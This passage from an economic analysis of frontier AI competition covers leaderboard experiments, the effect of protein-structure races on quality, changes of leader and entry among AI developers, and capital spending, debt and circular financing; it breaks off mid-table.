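Lemus and Marshall also ran an experiment that did not depend on their model. They assigned 220 students to 44 small Kaggle contests, each with five invited players and a $50 gift card prize, and showed a leaderboard in half of them. Contests with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions on average, compared with about 8 in those without one, and had higher best scores. The gap in submissions is far wider than the 21% in the simulations, perhaps partly because students without a leaderboard received no feedback, while simulated players could always see their own scores.

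The leaderboard did not noticeably affect entry. On average, 3.5 of the five invited students took part with a leaderboard and 3.2 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the simulations, the leaderboard increased submissions most in contests where the scores of strong teams varied widely, so the lead changed more often. This supports the prediction that contestants compete harder when the ranking is close. Public rankings of AI models may have a similar effect, since they are also imperfect and change often.

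Kaggle is a poor guide to secrecy between AI developers. Its teams need to submit their work to learn how good it is, whereas an AI developer can test a model privately and keep it back for months. The submissions that raised the top score arrived evenly throughout the contests, with no sign that teams saved them for the end. Kaggle also sets the prize, the deadline and the measure of success, whereas nobody sets these for frontier AI. Submission counts also measure attempts rather than spending.

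### Racing to solve proteins

Structural biologists, unlike participants in the contests above, have to choose between winning and being careful. To find the shape of a protein, they grow crystals of it, expose them to X-rays and fit a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. Spending more time on the crystals or the model generally gives a better structure, but the first team to publish gets more of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured how this competition affects quality. Their study is the closest field evidence on whether AI developers in a race will cut corners.

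In science, the advantage of publishing first is smaller than it would be in a winner-take-all race. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that teams that lose these races receive 21% fewer citations than the winners and are less likely to publish in top journals. If citations measured the whole reward, the loser would still get 79% of what the winner gets.

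In the model from *Race to the Bottom*, a scientist cannot see a rival's progress. She knows only that a rival exists with probability $g$ and that it started at most $\Delta$ months before or after she did, with every date equally likely. If both would spend the same time on the project, each extra month that she takes lowers her chance of finishing first by

$$\frac{g}{2\Delta}$$

If a researcher certainly has a rival who started within a year of her, a month's delay lowers her chance of finishing first by 4.2 percentage points. If the rival started within three months of her, the same delay lowers that chance by 16.7 points. Assuming the loser receives 79% of the winner's reward, and ignoring the effect of receiving the reward later, the extra month is worthwhile if it improves the work by at least 1% in the first case and about 4% in the second. As in the race models for AI, close rivals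 have the strongest reason to cut corners.

The model also predicts that the most important proteins will attract the most rivals and therefore receive the most hurried work. To test this, the researchers used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. Their main sample contains 20,434 proteins, each represented by the first structure that anyone deposited. They measured three things:

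- **Potential** is the number of citations that a structure could expect, ranked against other structures and predicted from facts known before the work began, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein.
- **Competition** means that a second team had already deposited its own structure of a nearly identical protein when the first team's became public.
- **Quality** combines the sharpness of the X-ray data, the fit between the model and data held back for checking, and the share of the protein bent at implausible angles. The archive calculates or checks these figures itself, so scientists cannot inflate them.

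Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were about 60% more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th percentile, although the probability was still only about 10%. Scientists finished work on the high-potential proteins two and a half months sooner, counting from the collection of the X-ray data, and the quality of that work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Adjusting for the size and complexity of proteins reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, which suggests that the gap does not arise mainly because important proteins are harder to solve. A clear gap also remained between projects led by the same scientist. The researchers also compared ordinary laboratories with structural-genomics groups, which aim to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they have less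 reason to worry about coming second.

| Change from low to high potential | Ordinary laboratories | Structural-genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower |

The two kinds of group produced work of similar quality on proteins with low potential, but a gap opened as potential rose. If difficulty rises with potential equally for both kinds of group, the difference between the columns, about 0.4 standard deviations, is the effect of competition. The study had no random assignment to ensure this. Hill and Stein consider the estimate conservative because the structural-genomics groups may also care somewhat about priority.

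A more direct comparison gives weaker support. Structures that ended up in a race were hardly worse than the rest. The researchers argue that fear of a rival is what lowers quality, and that the archive records few of the rivals that scientists feared. They therefore used the fact that human proteins attract more competition than similar proteins from other species. A rise of 3.3 percentage points in the chance of a race went with a fall in quality of about 0.2 standard deviations. That estimate is valid only if nothing else about human proteins affects the quality of their structures.

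A survey experiment avoids these problems but relies on hypothetical answers. The researchers told some structural biologists that a rival was almost certainly working on the same project and told others that this was very unlikely. Those told to expect a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others. Their score for planned checks, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4% lower. They may have been reluctant to admit carelessness, or may have planned to save most of the time in other ways. Results from more than 8,000 scientists in several fields mostly pointed in the same direction.

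About 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures were not sharp enough to meet a common standard for designing drugs. Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but usually by repeating the whole experiment, at about $120,000 per structure. The researchers estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

This race resembles frontier AI more than the organised contests do, because nobody sets the prize or the deadline, rivals work in secret, and more of them enter when the prize is larger. The results suggest that even a moderate prize for coming first can make experts less careful, so an AI race could affect safety even if it were not winner-take-all.

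Safety differs from quality, though, in how much harm a failure can do and who bears it. A poor protein structure wastes money and delays other research, but the field survives and another team can replace the structure. A shared AI disaster might allow no second attempt, so a developer that feared one for itself would have a stronger reason for care than any of these scientists had. But a scientist who rushes bears much of the loss, because poor work earns less credit. A developer whose mistakes mainly harm other people would have less reason to slow down.

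## Observed entrants and changes of leader in frontier AI

Frontier AI has no official ranking, and the several unofficial ones often disagree about who is first. All of them have shown several developers close together at the top since early 2024, and more developers have come close to that group. This crowding may have attracted entrants or resulted from their entry.

### How long a lead lasts

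The research group Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o1 had the next longest lead, at a little over three months. The Decoder, an AI news site, counted 17 changes of top model between February 2024 and mid-2026, with a median time at the top of about seven weeks.

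Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, counts only 12 times that the record passed from one company to another between March 2023 and November 2026, so at least five of those 17 changes left the same company in front. The 12 changes between companies matter more to a firm deciding whether to enter, because a company does not become easier to beat when it replaces its own best model.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes another widely used index. Its *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) placed OpenAI, Google and xAI in front. The table below gives the three leading companies' best scores on six dates in 2026. The first two rows come from The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* and *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, the third from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), and the rest from Artificial Analysis.

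| Date in 2026 | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | OpenAI 50 | Anthropic 49 | Google 48 |
| February | Google 57 | Anthropic 53 | OpenAI 51 |
| June 7 | Anthropic 61 | OpenAI 60 | Google 57 |
| September, new tests | Anthropic 53 | OpenAI 53 | Meta 48 |
| October 27, new tests | Anthropic 58 | OpenAI 57 | Google 50 |
| October 28 | Google 59 | Anthropic 58 | OpenAI 57 |

On five of the six dates, the second company was within about a point of the first. The third was two to eight points behind. Three weeks after the last of these dates, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with about 62 points and Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

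An Anthropic model was first or tied for first on each date from June 7 to October 27. Much of the movement in that period was between Anthropic models. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 led for about a week before Claude Fable 5 replaced it, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*.

Gaps this small also depend on the choice of tests. On September 3, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put that model five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Later that month, after Artificial Analysis changed its tests, the two models tied. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with GPT-6 Astra on September 30 and was seven points behind it four weeks later, again after a change of tests. Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable, so the table shows who led on each date but not how fast anyone improved.

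Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between anonymous answers, gave a different order. In the week of November 9, Google held the first two places, Meta the third and Anthropic the next five, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). OpenAI, third on Artificial Analysis' index at the end of October, had no model in the top eight. The scores work like chess ratings, so the 19-point gap between first and fourth place implies that users would prefer the first model to the fourth only about 53% of the time.

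Observers did not expect leads to last. When Claude Opus 4.6 took first place in February 2026, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* already named an OpenAI model that might overtake it. In *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, the forecasting company FutureSearch asked whether Anthropic and Google would stay ahead of OpenAI and whether 2026 would be xAI's year.

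### Luck, timing and secrecy

Frequent changes of leader can result from staggered release dates, so they do not prove that luck decides the race. Suppose three equally capable companies each release a model every three months, one month apart. The top place would change every month, even if everyone could predict exactly what each company would achieve. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon only about two weeks after its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, became available to paying users, according to 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026).

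Google's recovery that autumn is harder to explain by timing alone. Google had released no new model above its cheaper Flash class for more than seven months. Its previous large model scored 30 when the leaders scored 53, and its best Flash model scored 41. Judging by its public products in mid-September, Google looked far behind. It then matched the leaders with a single release, Argon.

Public rankings cover only part of this hidden capability. When Artificial Analysis put Carbon first in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), only selected users had access to it. Anthropic's partners likewise used Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws before the model's public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws that June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. A rival without access to the model could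 therefore see some of its effects.

METR, an independent evaluator, examined benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models between August and October 2026. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, Anthropic's models had improved by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year since. A three-month delay between finishing a model and releasing it would hide about 4 points of progress at the earlier pace and about 7 at the recent one. By comparison, Claude Fable 5 led Epoch's public ranking by one point in June 2026, according to ProPakistani.

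If every company waited equally long to release its models, the hidden ranking would match the public one. But a company that waited three months longer than its rivals could have a secret lead several times the visible gap. Outsiders can't check this because, as Globaia notes, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The record therefore supports the view that companies are close together in public rankings and that some capability is hidden. It provides little evidence about outcome noise, which would lead companies to get very different results from similar efforts.

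### How far behind the followers are

Many of the developers just behind the leaders release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag by finding when a public closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

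The count in days does not show that closed models have recently improved faster. On the index Raschka used, Ergo was 14 points below Kimi, which was 31 points below the leader. Closed models took 84 days to gain those 14 points, almost as long as they took to gain the next 31.

Other measurements give longer lags:

| Measurement | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall, October 2025 | About 3 months |
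| Epoch AI, overall, early 2026 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 months |

The first three rows come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the last two from *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks. The longer lag on private tests suggests that some open models do better on questions that their developers could see or prepare for. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index to use mostly private questions or answers, and the gap between the best closed and open models widened from 3 points to 12.

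Open models' lag behind the frontier has not closed steadily either. Jamie Dborin of the AI company Doubleword forecast in *Prediction* that a frontier open model would arrive on December 3, 2026. On that day, Kimi was still three months behind. In cybersecurity, though, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the lag had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months for more recent models.

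A lag of three to ten months is shorter than the year GPT-4 spent in the lead, but it may still affect which firms earn money. China's six leading AI firms, several of which release open models, earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

### Who has entered

Hundreds of firms train AI models of some kind, but this section counts a developer as a contestant only once it has released its own general-purpose model that performs at a level the best public model first reached no more than six months earlier. Products built on another company's model do not count.

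| Developer | Near the frontier by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | GPT-4 led for about a year |
| Anthropic | Early 2024 | Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 |
| Meta | July 2024 | Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind |
| DeepSeek | January 2025 | R1 was 130 days behind |
| xAI | Early 2025 | Among Artificial Analysis' three leaders |
| Google | Early 2025 | Among Artificial Analysis' three leaders |
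| Z.ai | February 2026 | GLM-5 was one point below GPT-5.2 |
| Alibaba, MiniMax, Xiaomi | June 2026 | Close to a score that Google had reached in February |
| Moonshot | July 2026 | Kimi K3 was 95 days behind |
| Amazon | December 2026 | Ergo was 175 days behind |

By this count, the field grew from one developer at the end of 2023 to three a year later, six at the end of 2025 and twelve in December 2026. The count uses the latest date on which each developer could have qualified, so it probably exaggerates the jump in 2026. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 among the key releases of 2025, and either company may have qualified that year.

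The dates also depend on which tests are used. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 only 71 days behind the frontier in July 2024, but SemiAnalysis, using different tests, found that no open model matched OpenAI's GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 that December.

SpaceX's absorption of xAI changed a contestant's owner but not the number of contestants. Exits are harder to date because a developer that gives up rarely announces it, and its old models stay in the rankings. At least ten of the twelve developers released a new model after early June 2026. The other two, MiniMax and Xiaomi, still had models within eight points of first place in June.

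The French developer Mistral has fallen behind the frontier without shutting down. SemiAnalysis describes its Mixtral model as progress towards GPT-4's level in December 2023, but OpenAI then moved ahead again. Lambert's list of key open models includes no Mistral models from after that date.

### Did a close ranking attract them?

The number of contestants rose as leads became shorter, as the theory predicts if a known lead deters entry. But this is partly an effect of the counting rule, which includes only developers close to the leader. The count rises when existing developers close the gap, even if nobody new has joined. New rivals also cause changes in the lead, rather than only responding to them.

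The dates when firms committed themselves are better evidence, and they suggest the opposite. Founders started xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral in 2023, when GPT-4 was far ahead of every other model. Meta released Llama 2 in July of that year. GPT-4's large and visible lead did not deter these firms, perhaps because they expected it to shrink or because GPT-4 had shown how large the prize might be.

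The cost of competing hasn't kept new firms out. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth at fourfold a year. If entry costs rose that fast and the prize stayed the same, the free-entry formula would halve the number of firms every year. The number grew instead, which suggests that the expected prize has risen or followers can join for much less than the leaders spend. Anthropic's figure includes the cost of serving customers, which is not a cost of entry.

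Naudé and Dimitri's prediction of about half a dozen serious contenders holds if "serious" means having a realistic chance of leading, but not if it means training nearly comparable models. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached first place on Artificial Analysis' index in the 2026 readings above, while the six-month rule gives twelve contestants. If that rule were applied to the private tests, where open models trail by eight to ten months, most of the developers that rely on open models would drop out, leaving roughly half a dozen.

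The model was less accurate about who the contenders would be. Of the three companies whose patents Naudé and Dimitri highlighted, Google has led, Amazon qualified for the list only in December 2026, and IBM is not on it.

Twelve contestants are also far more than theory predicts for an all-pay auction with two or three prizes and a fixed ranking. Siegel's exception may apply, since more firms can take part when their advantages differ in kind. Five companies each had the best result on at least one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' October index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led a test of work in a computer terminal, although it was 12 points behind overall, and Meta led a test of reading professional documents. A developer may reasonably stay in the race for one of these uses without expecting to win the whole market.

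Google kept competing during its long absence from the top, which also counts against the prediction that firms stop competing when they fall behind. But Google could fund its effort to catch up from its other businesses, and a start-up that fell equally far behind might not have survived.

### Neolabs

Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. In *Our Seed Round* (2026), Dean announced that the company had raised $1.2 billion and had a team of 43. Its investors include Alphabet, Google's parent company. Discovery Loop disclosed no valuation, and its commercial plans remain undefined, according to *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026).

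Discovery Loop does not yet count as an entrant under the rule above. Its seed round, though very large for a three-month-old company, would pay for only about eleven days of Anthropic's computing at the third-quarter rate, so the company cannot win by spending more on the same methods.

Dean describes a different route, in which software agents propose and test improvements to the company's models and infrastructure. They have completed more than 5,000 of these automated loops. Dean also claims that the company is at least ten times as productive per person as others, but doesn't say how productivity was measured. If AI could reliably improve AI in this way, a small company might overtake the established developers and win much the same prize they want. Discovery Loop therefore looks like a bet on leapfrogging, at least for now. But it also aims to solve problems in science and engineering,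 which could support a profitable business even if another company had the best general model.

Thinking Machines, another start-up, seems further from the main contest. In November 2026 it released Inkling 2 Mini, a small model with an unusual design that loops through parts of its network more than once. Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 20, about 40 points below the leaders, but found that few models do as well with so few active parameters. That efficiency is useful to customers who want cheap models, and the release may also be a test of a method the company hopes to scale up.

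A neolab's actions after an early success should show which prize it wants. A company seeking the leaders' prize would need to raise much more money and train a large general model. One with a different aim could stay small, sell specialised tools or never appear on a general index. A sale to a large developer would be ambiguous, because the buyer could be paying for a promising method or for good researchers whose attempt had failed.

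Alphabet, Google's owner, has a stake in Discovery Loop and would share in the gains if it succeeded. The new company's success would therefore hurt Alphabet less than an unrelated rival's would. Konrad's result on shared ownership suggests that such stakes can soften competition, but Alphabet's stake would have to be large for the effect to matter.

### Other reasons to enter

Firms may have entered for reasons that have little to do with uncertainty about the leader, such as cheap capital. Discovery Loop had more offers of investment than it accepted, even before it had described a product. If cheap capital is the main cause, many entrants should have had no realistic path to the frontier, and entry should fall when investors become cautious, even if the top companies remain close.

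Experienced researchers can also start companies wherever they can take their knowledge with them. All four founders of Discovery Loop, for example, came from Google. This explanation predicts that new firms will appear soon after well-known researchers leave a leading company, and that firms without such people will take longer to catch up. It applies even when one company is far ahead, since researchers might leave a dominant company as readily as one in a tight race.

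A third possibility is that catching up has become cheaper. Followers can study published methods, build on open models and train on the outputs of stronger models. Epoch AI says DeepSeek's R1 rivals OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. If this is the main cause, new firms should quickly reach levels that others have already passed but rarely take the lead. The record since 2025 fits that pattern well. The six developers that first appear in the table in 2026 all qualified as followers, and none had led Artificial Analysis' overall index by early December.

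Governments may also support developers for reasons of security or national independence. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers. Such projects can continue with no prospect of winning the commercial prize. National policy may also partly explain why China has so many developers. Their low share of revenue does not establish this, since private firms also accept losses while they pursue a future market. Policy would be the better explanation if entry followed subsidies or restrictions on foreign chips and models, regardless of who was leading.

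These causes can operate together, and a count of firms cannot distinguish them. A period in which one company pulled far ahead while capital stayed cheap would be better evidence. New entry should then slow if a close ranking attracts firms, but if cheap imitation attracts them, it should continue as long as followers can still reach the leader's old level within a few months.

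## Observed capital flows into frontier AI

Cheap capital may have drawn start-ups into frontier AI, but companies that were already rich do most of the spending. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX together invested at an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026). That was three times their rate at the start of 2025 and seven times that at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Whether they are spending too much depends largely on the size of the prize, which nobody can observe directly.

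### What the totals count

Published totals differ because they cover different companies and periods. The table combines Klein's figures with those in Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026) and in *Progress and peril* (2026), a chapter of the BIS annual report.

| Source | Spending covered | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and Wachter | Five largest US technology firms, 2025 | $380 billion |
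| Wachter and Wachter | The same firms, 2026 forecast | About $760 billion |
| BIS | AI-related spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, 2025 and 2026 together | Over $1 trillion |
| Klein | Those five companies and SpaceX, third quarter of 2026 | About $250 billion |
| Klein | All US business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings, third quarter of 2026 | 2.5% of US output |

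The last figure averaged 1.3% between 2009 and 2024, so the boom is large even for the whole American economy.

None of these totals measures the frontier contest alone. A company's capital expenditure includes whatever else it builds, such as Amazon's warehouses or SpaceX's rockets. The spenders and the contestants also only partly overlap. Klein points out that Amazon and Oracle concentrate on selling computing capacity to others. Anthropic and OpenAI compete at the frontier mostly with rented computers.

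Adding these rentals to capital expenditure would count the same chips twice. Suppose Amazon invests $10 billion in an AI developer, the developer spends the money on renting Amazon's computers, and Amazon buys $10 billion of chips to fill the order. A tally of funding rounds, contracts and capital expenditure would come to $30 billion, although Amazon has bought only $10 billion of chips. The calculations below therefore use capital expenditure alone.

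Headline totals for AI deals often combine firm commitments with much weaker ones. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) separates signed or filed contracts from announcements, letters of intent and analysts' totals. It lists OpenAI's agreement to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years as a reported contract with undisclosed terms. The widely quoted totals of more than $800 billion and $1.15 trillion for such deals mix all these categories.

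Spending grew faster once the ranking became close. Klein's multiples imply that the six companies increased their investment by roughly half each year between the end of 2022 and the start of 2025, and have roughly doubled it each year since. Contest theory predicts that close rivals spend more, but AI products also improved and gained many more customers over the same period. Growth in demand alone could have produced the acceleration.

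### Borrowing and listings

Early in the boom, the largest companies could pay for data centres out of their earnings. Their commitments now exceed their free cash flow, according to the BIS, and some have issued debt to cover the difference. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) describes this as a move from cash flows to debt. By October, *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) reported that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements were financing a rising share of the spending.

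In a typical off-balance-sheet arrangement, a separate company borrows from private credit funds and other institutions to build a data centre. The AI company holds a minority stake in the borrower, signs a long lease on the data centre and may guarantee some of the borrower's obligations. The BIS calls this shadow borrowing, because the lease resembles a debt but most of it stays off the AI company's balance sheet. The AI company reports lease payments over many years instead of a large upfront investment, so the totals above may miss some of what it has committed.

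Many of these leases contain exit clauses, so a company that falls behind may be able to leave and shift some of its losses to its lenders, who would then own a data centre that few others want.

Ordinary debt has a similar effect. Suppose a data centre costs 100 and is equally likely to end up worth 180 or 20, so on average it breaks even. The owners put in 20 and borrow 80 without interest. In the good case they keep 100 after repaying the loan, and in the bad case they get nothing, so they receive 50 on average for their 20. The lenders get back 50 on average for their 80.

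Lenders who understood the odds would charge enough interest to cover this loss. But the terms of AI deals are often poorly disclosed, and the BIS warns that borrowers may pledge the same asset more than once. *The AI investment race* cites a 1986 article by Brander and Lewis on how limited liability affects competition.

Developers have also turned to the stock market. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is already listed. Anthropic has filed an S-1, the document a company must submit before selling shares to the American public, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was listed when Klein wrote on November 3, 2026. In the filing, Anthropic says it is developing its own data-centre infrastructure to depend less on cloud providers. It leases buildings, buys some of the equipment and arranges dedicated power supplies, and it expects its capital expenditure to increase significantly.

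A developer that owns specialised chips has more to lose than one that rents, because it has to use them or sell them at whatever price it can get, while a renter can shrink when its contracts end. A stock market listing reduces secrecy, since rivals can learn from audited accounts how much a developer spends, though not how good its unreleased models are.

### The BIS model of the investment race

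Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul of the Bank for International Settlements modelled this spending in *The AI investment race*. In his model, firms compete for a few dominant positions, commit money before they know how much the technology will earn, and finance part of their spending with debt and stakes in one another. Simpler examples show the effect of each assumption.

The number of dominant positions affects how much firms spend to reach them. Suppose five equal firms compete in a lottery for a total prize of 100. Under the rule for several prizes described earlier, they spend 80 in total if one firm takes everything, 67.5 if the prize is split equally between two positions, and 52 if it is split equally among three. The BIS paper cites Clark and Riis's 1996 analysis of such multi-winner contests.

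Firms also overspend because part of each one's gain comes from its rivals. Let $K$ be total investment in capacity and $R(K)$ the revenue it brings to the whole industry. If two equal firms share revenue in proportion to their capacity, an extra dollar of investment brings its owner

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{R(K)}{K}+\frac12\,R'(K)$$

The first term is the revenue the firm gains from its larger share of the market, and the second is its half of the new revenue that the extra capacity creates. The first exceeds the second when customers will pay less for each additional unit. Firms acting together would invest until new revenue per dollar, $R'(K)$, fell to one dollar. Competing firms invest until the whole expression falls to one dollar.

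Suppose 1% more capacity raises industry revenue by $\theta$%. A low $\theta$ means demand is less elastic, so prices must fall further for customers to buy the extra capacity.

| $\theta$ | Investment that maximises joint profit | Investment by competing firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 180 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 225 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 302 |

When demand is less elastic, more of each firm's gain comes from customers it takes from its rival. Rungcharoenkitkul finds the same pattern in his own model, where less elastic demand raises investment from about 1.5 times the efficient level to about three times. At the current investment rate of $1 trillion a year, about $330 billion a year would be excess at the lower multiple and about $670 billion at the higher one.

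But the table includes only the firms' profits. Customers benefit from cheaper and more plentiful AI, and if their gains count in full, the same two firms invest too little. When $\theta$ is 0.8, they build 59% of the capacity that would be best for firms and customers together. In the BIS model, investment still exceeds the social optimum, probably because firms there profit from their position as well as from the capacity they sell. If position matters less in the real market, the excess could be much smaller or disappear.

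The contest also affects when firms invest. Suppose two firms can each build a data centre for 100 now, or wait a year to learn whether demand is strong or weak, which are equally likely. Strong demand is worth 360 in total, and weak demand is worth 40 to each firm that has built. If both firms wait, they build only when demand is strong. Each then earns 180 before the cost of building, which makes its average profit 40 across the two cases. If both build now, each makes an average profit of 10 and loses 60 when demand is weak.

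The two firms do better if both wait, but suppose a firm that builds alone gains a head start and takes 250 of the strong market. Its average profit is 45, while a firm that waits as its rival builds makes only 5. Each firm therefore builds now, whatever it expects the other to do, and both are exposed to a bust they would have avoided by waiting. In the BIS model too, the rush to gain a head start makes a bust more likely.

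If specialised chips sell in a bust for half of what they are worth to their owner, an indebted firm must sell chips it values at 20 to repay a debt of 10. The most likely buyers are other AI companies, which may also be short of money, so prices fall further when several firms sell at once.

Rungcharoenkitkul calibrated the model with company accounts and disclosed deals to quantify these effects. BIS used a version of it to compare cumulative investment between 2025 and 2030 in two scenarios. In the first, AI earns its full expected revenue. In the second, the bad scenario mentioned earlier, productivity falls by half, some partnerships between AI companies dissolve, indebted firms sell assets cheaply, and the sector as a whole can lose money. According to the working paper, the boom can last only if AI proves highly productive.

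The calibration does not test whether competition for position caused the spending, because a forecast of very high demand could justify the same accounts and deals. BIS also compares AI with the booms in canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and dotcom companies in the 1990s. All four ended in a bust, but BIS chose them as examples of boom and bust, so they are weak evidence of how often investment booms end that way.

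### When contestants own parts of one another

Many AI companies are each other's investors, suppliers and customers, whereas the models in the earlier sections mostly treat contestants as separate firms that gain nothing when a rival wins. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) identifies 972 investment relationships between 2021 and 2025 among 1,246 AI firms, ranging from chipmakers to application developers. It calls an investment relationship circular if the two firms also traded with each other at any time in those five years.

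| Measure, 2021–2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| AI firms' outgoing investment that went into deals with other AI firms, by value | 28.7% |
| Investment received by AI firms that came through deals with other AI firms, by value | 55.2% |
| Deals between AI firms that were circular, by number | 16.1% |
| Deals between AI firms that were circular, by value | 46.4% |

About a quarter of all disclosed investment in AI firms came through circular deals (the second share multiplied by the fourth). The last two shares imply that circular deals were on average about 4.5 times as large as other deals between AI firms. In 64% of circular relationships, the investor also supplied the company it invested in, as when a cloud provider buys a stake in a developer that rents its computers. The rest include customers that finance their suppliers and pairs of firms that sell to each other.

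These shares probably overstate how much money suppliers put in. If a cloud provider contributes $1 billion to a $10 billion funding round, Frost and colleagues count the whole $10 billion as circular, because the data do not show how much each investor contributed. Their definition is also broader than the usual one in the press, which requires the investment and the purchase to be part of the same deal.

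Such deals can make business sense. A supplier sees how heavily a customer uses its products and how quickly the customer is growing, which outside lenders may not know. The customer secures inputs that are in short supply. Circular financing therefore doesn't prove that demand is inflated, though it makes demand harder to judge from outside.

An investment's effect on a contest depends on whether ownership or supply matters more to the investor. Suppose two firms compete in a lottery for a prize of 100, and one owns 20% of the other. If the owner loses, it still receives 20 through its stake, so it has only 80 to gain from winning. It spends about 20 and its rival about 25, so total spending falls to about 44, from 50 without the stake.

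A supplier's profit margin has the opposite effect. Suppose a cloud provider keeps 40 cents of every dollar that a developer spends on its computers. If the provider invests $10 billion in the developer and the developer spends it all on that cloud, the investment costs the provider a net $6 billion. The provider can therefore afford to fund the developer more generously than an outside investor would, and the developer can spend more on the contest. A chipmaker that sells to every contestant gains from higher spending regardless of who wins.

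*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the industry as two blocs, with Microsoft behind OpenAI, and Amazon and Google behind Anthropic. It treats OpenAI and Anthropic as, in practice, the flagship AI products of rival cloud businesses. Counting blocs instead of firms would lower the predicted spending, because five equal contestants in a lottery contest together spend 80% of the prize's value, while three spend 67%.

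The field is better described as a network of partly overlapping interests than as two blocs or a dozen independent firms. Google competes with Anthropic through its Gemini models. Klein lists Microsoft as well as Amazon and Google among the cloud providers that Anthropic wants to depend on less, and OpenAI buys computing from Oracle.

The same network can spread losses. If a developer fails, its cloud provider loses a customer and the value of its stake, and may then buy fewer chips. In *The AI investment race*, stress at one firm can spread to others this way, especially when a few firms hold most of the connections.

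### Spending against revenue and the prize

Rent dissipation in AI should count only the spending that a company could not recover if it lost the race. Let $S$ be total spending, $R$ the present value of the profit that the new capacity would earn if its owner lost, and $V$ the prize. Dissipation is then

$$\frac{S-R}{V}$$

$S$ is about $1.14 trillion for 2025 and 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter's figures. If the equipment lasts five years, the companies would need about $300 billion a year in additional profit before depreciation to recover this spending with a 10% annual return. If half of every dollar of sales pays for electricity, staff and other running costs, they would need about $600 billion a year in additional sales. If the equipment lasts ten years, about $370 billion would be enough. Each further year of spending at the current rate adds almost as much again to the sales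 needed.

Wachter and Wachter warn that the companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in proportion to their spending. In the formula, additional profit of $150 a year for every $300 needed would recover half the cost. Profit that only the winners would earn counts as part of the prize instead.

Each row of the table uses a different annual advantage of winning over losing. The advantage lasts forever, and future profits are discounted at 10% a year. The last column matches the earlier example of a data centre that keeps 70% of its value after its owner loses.

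| Winners' annual advantage | Prize | Dissipation if losers recover nothing | If they recover half | If they recover 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
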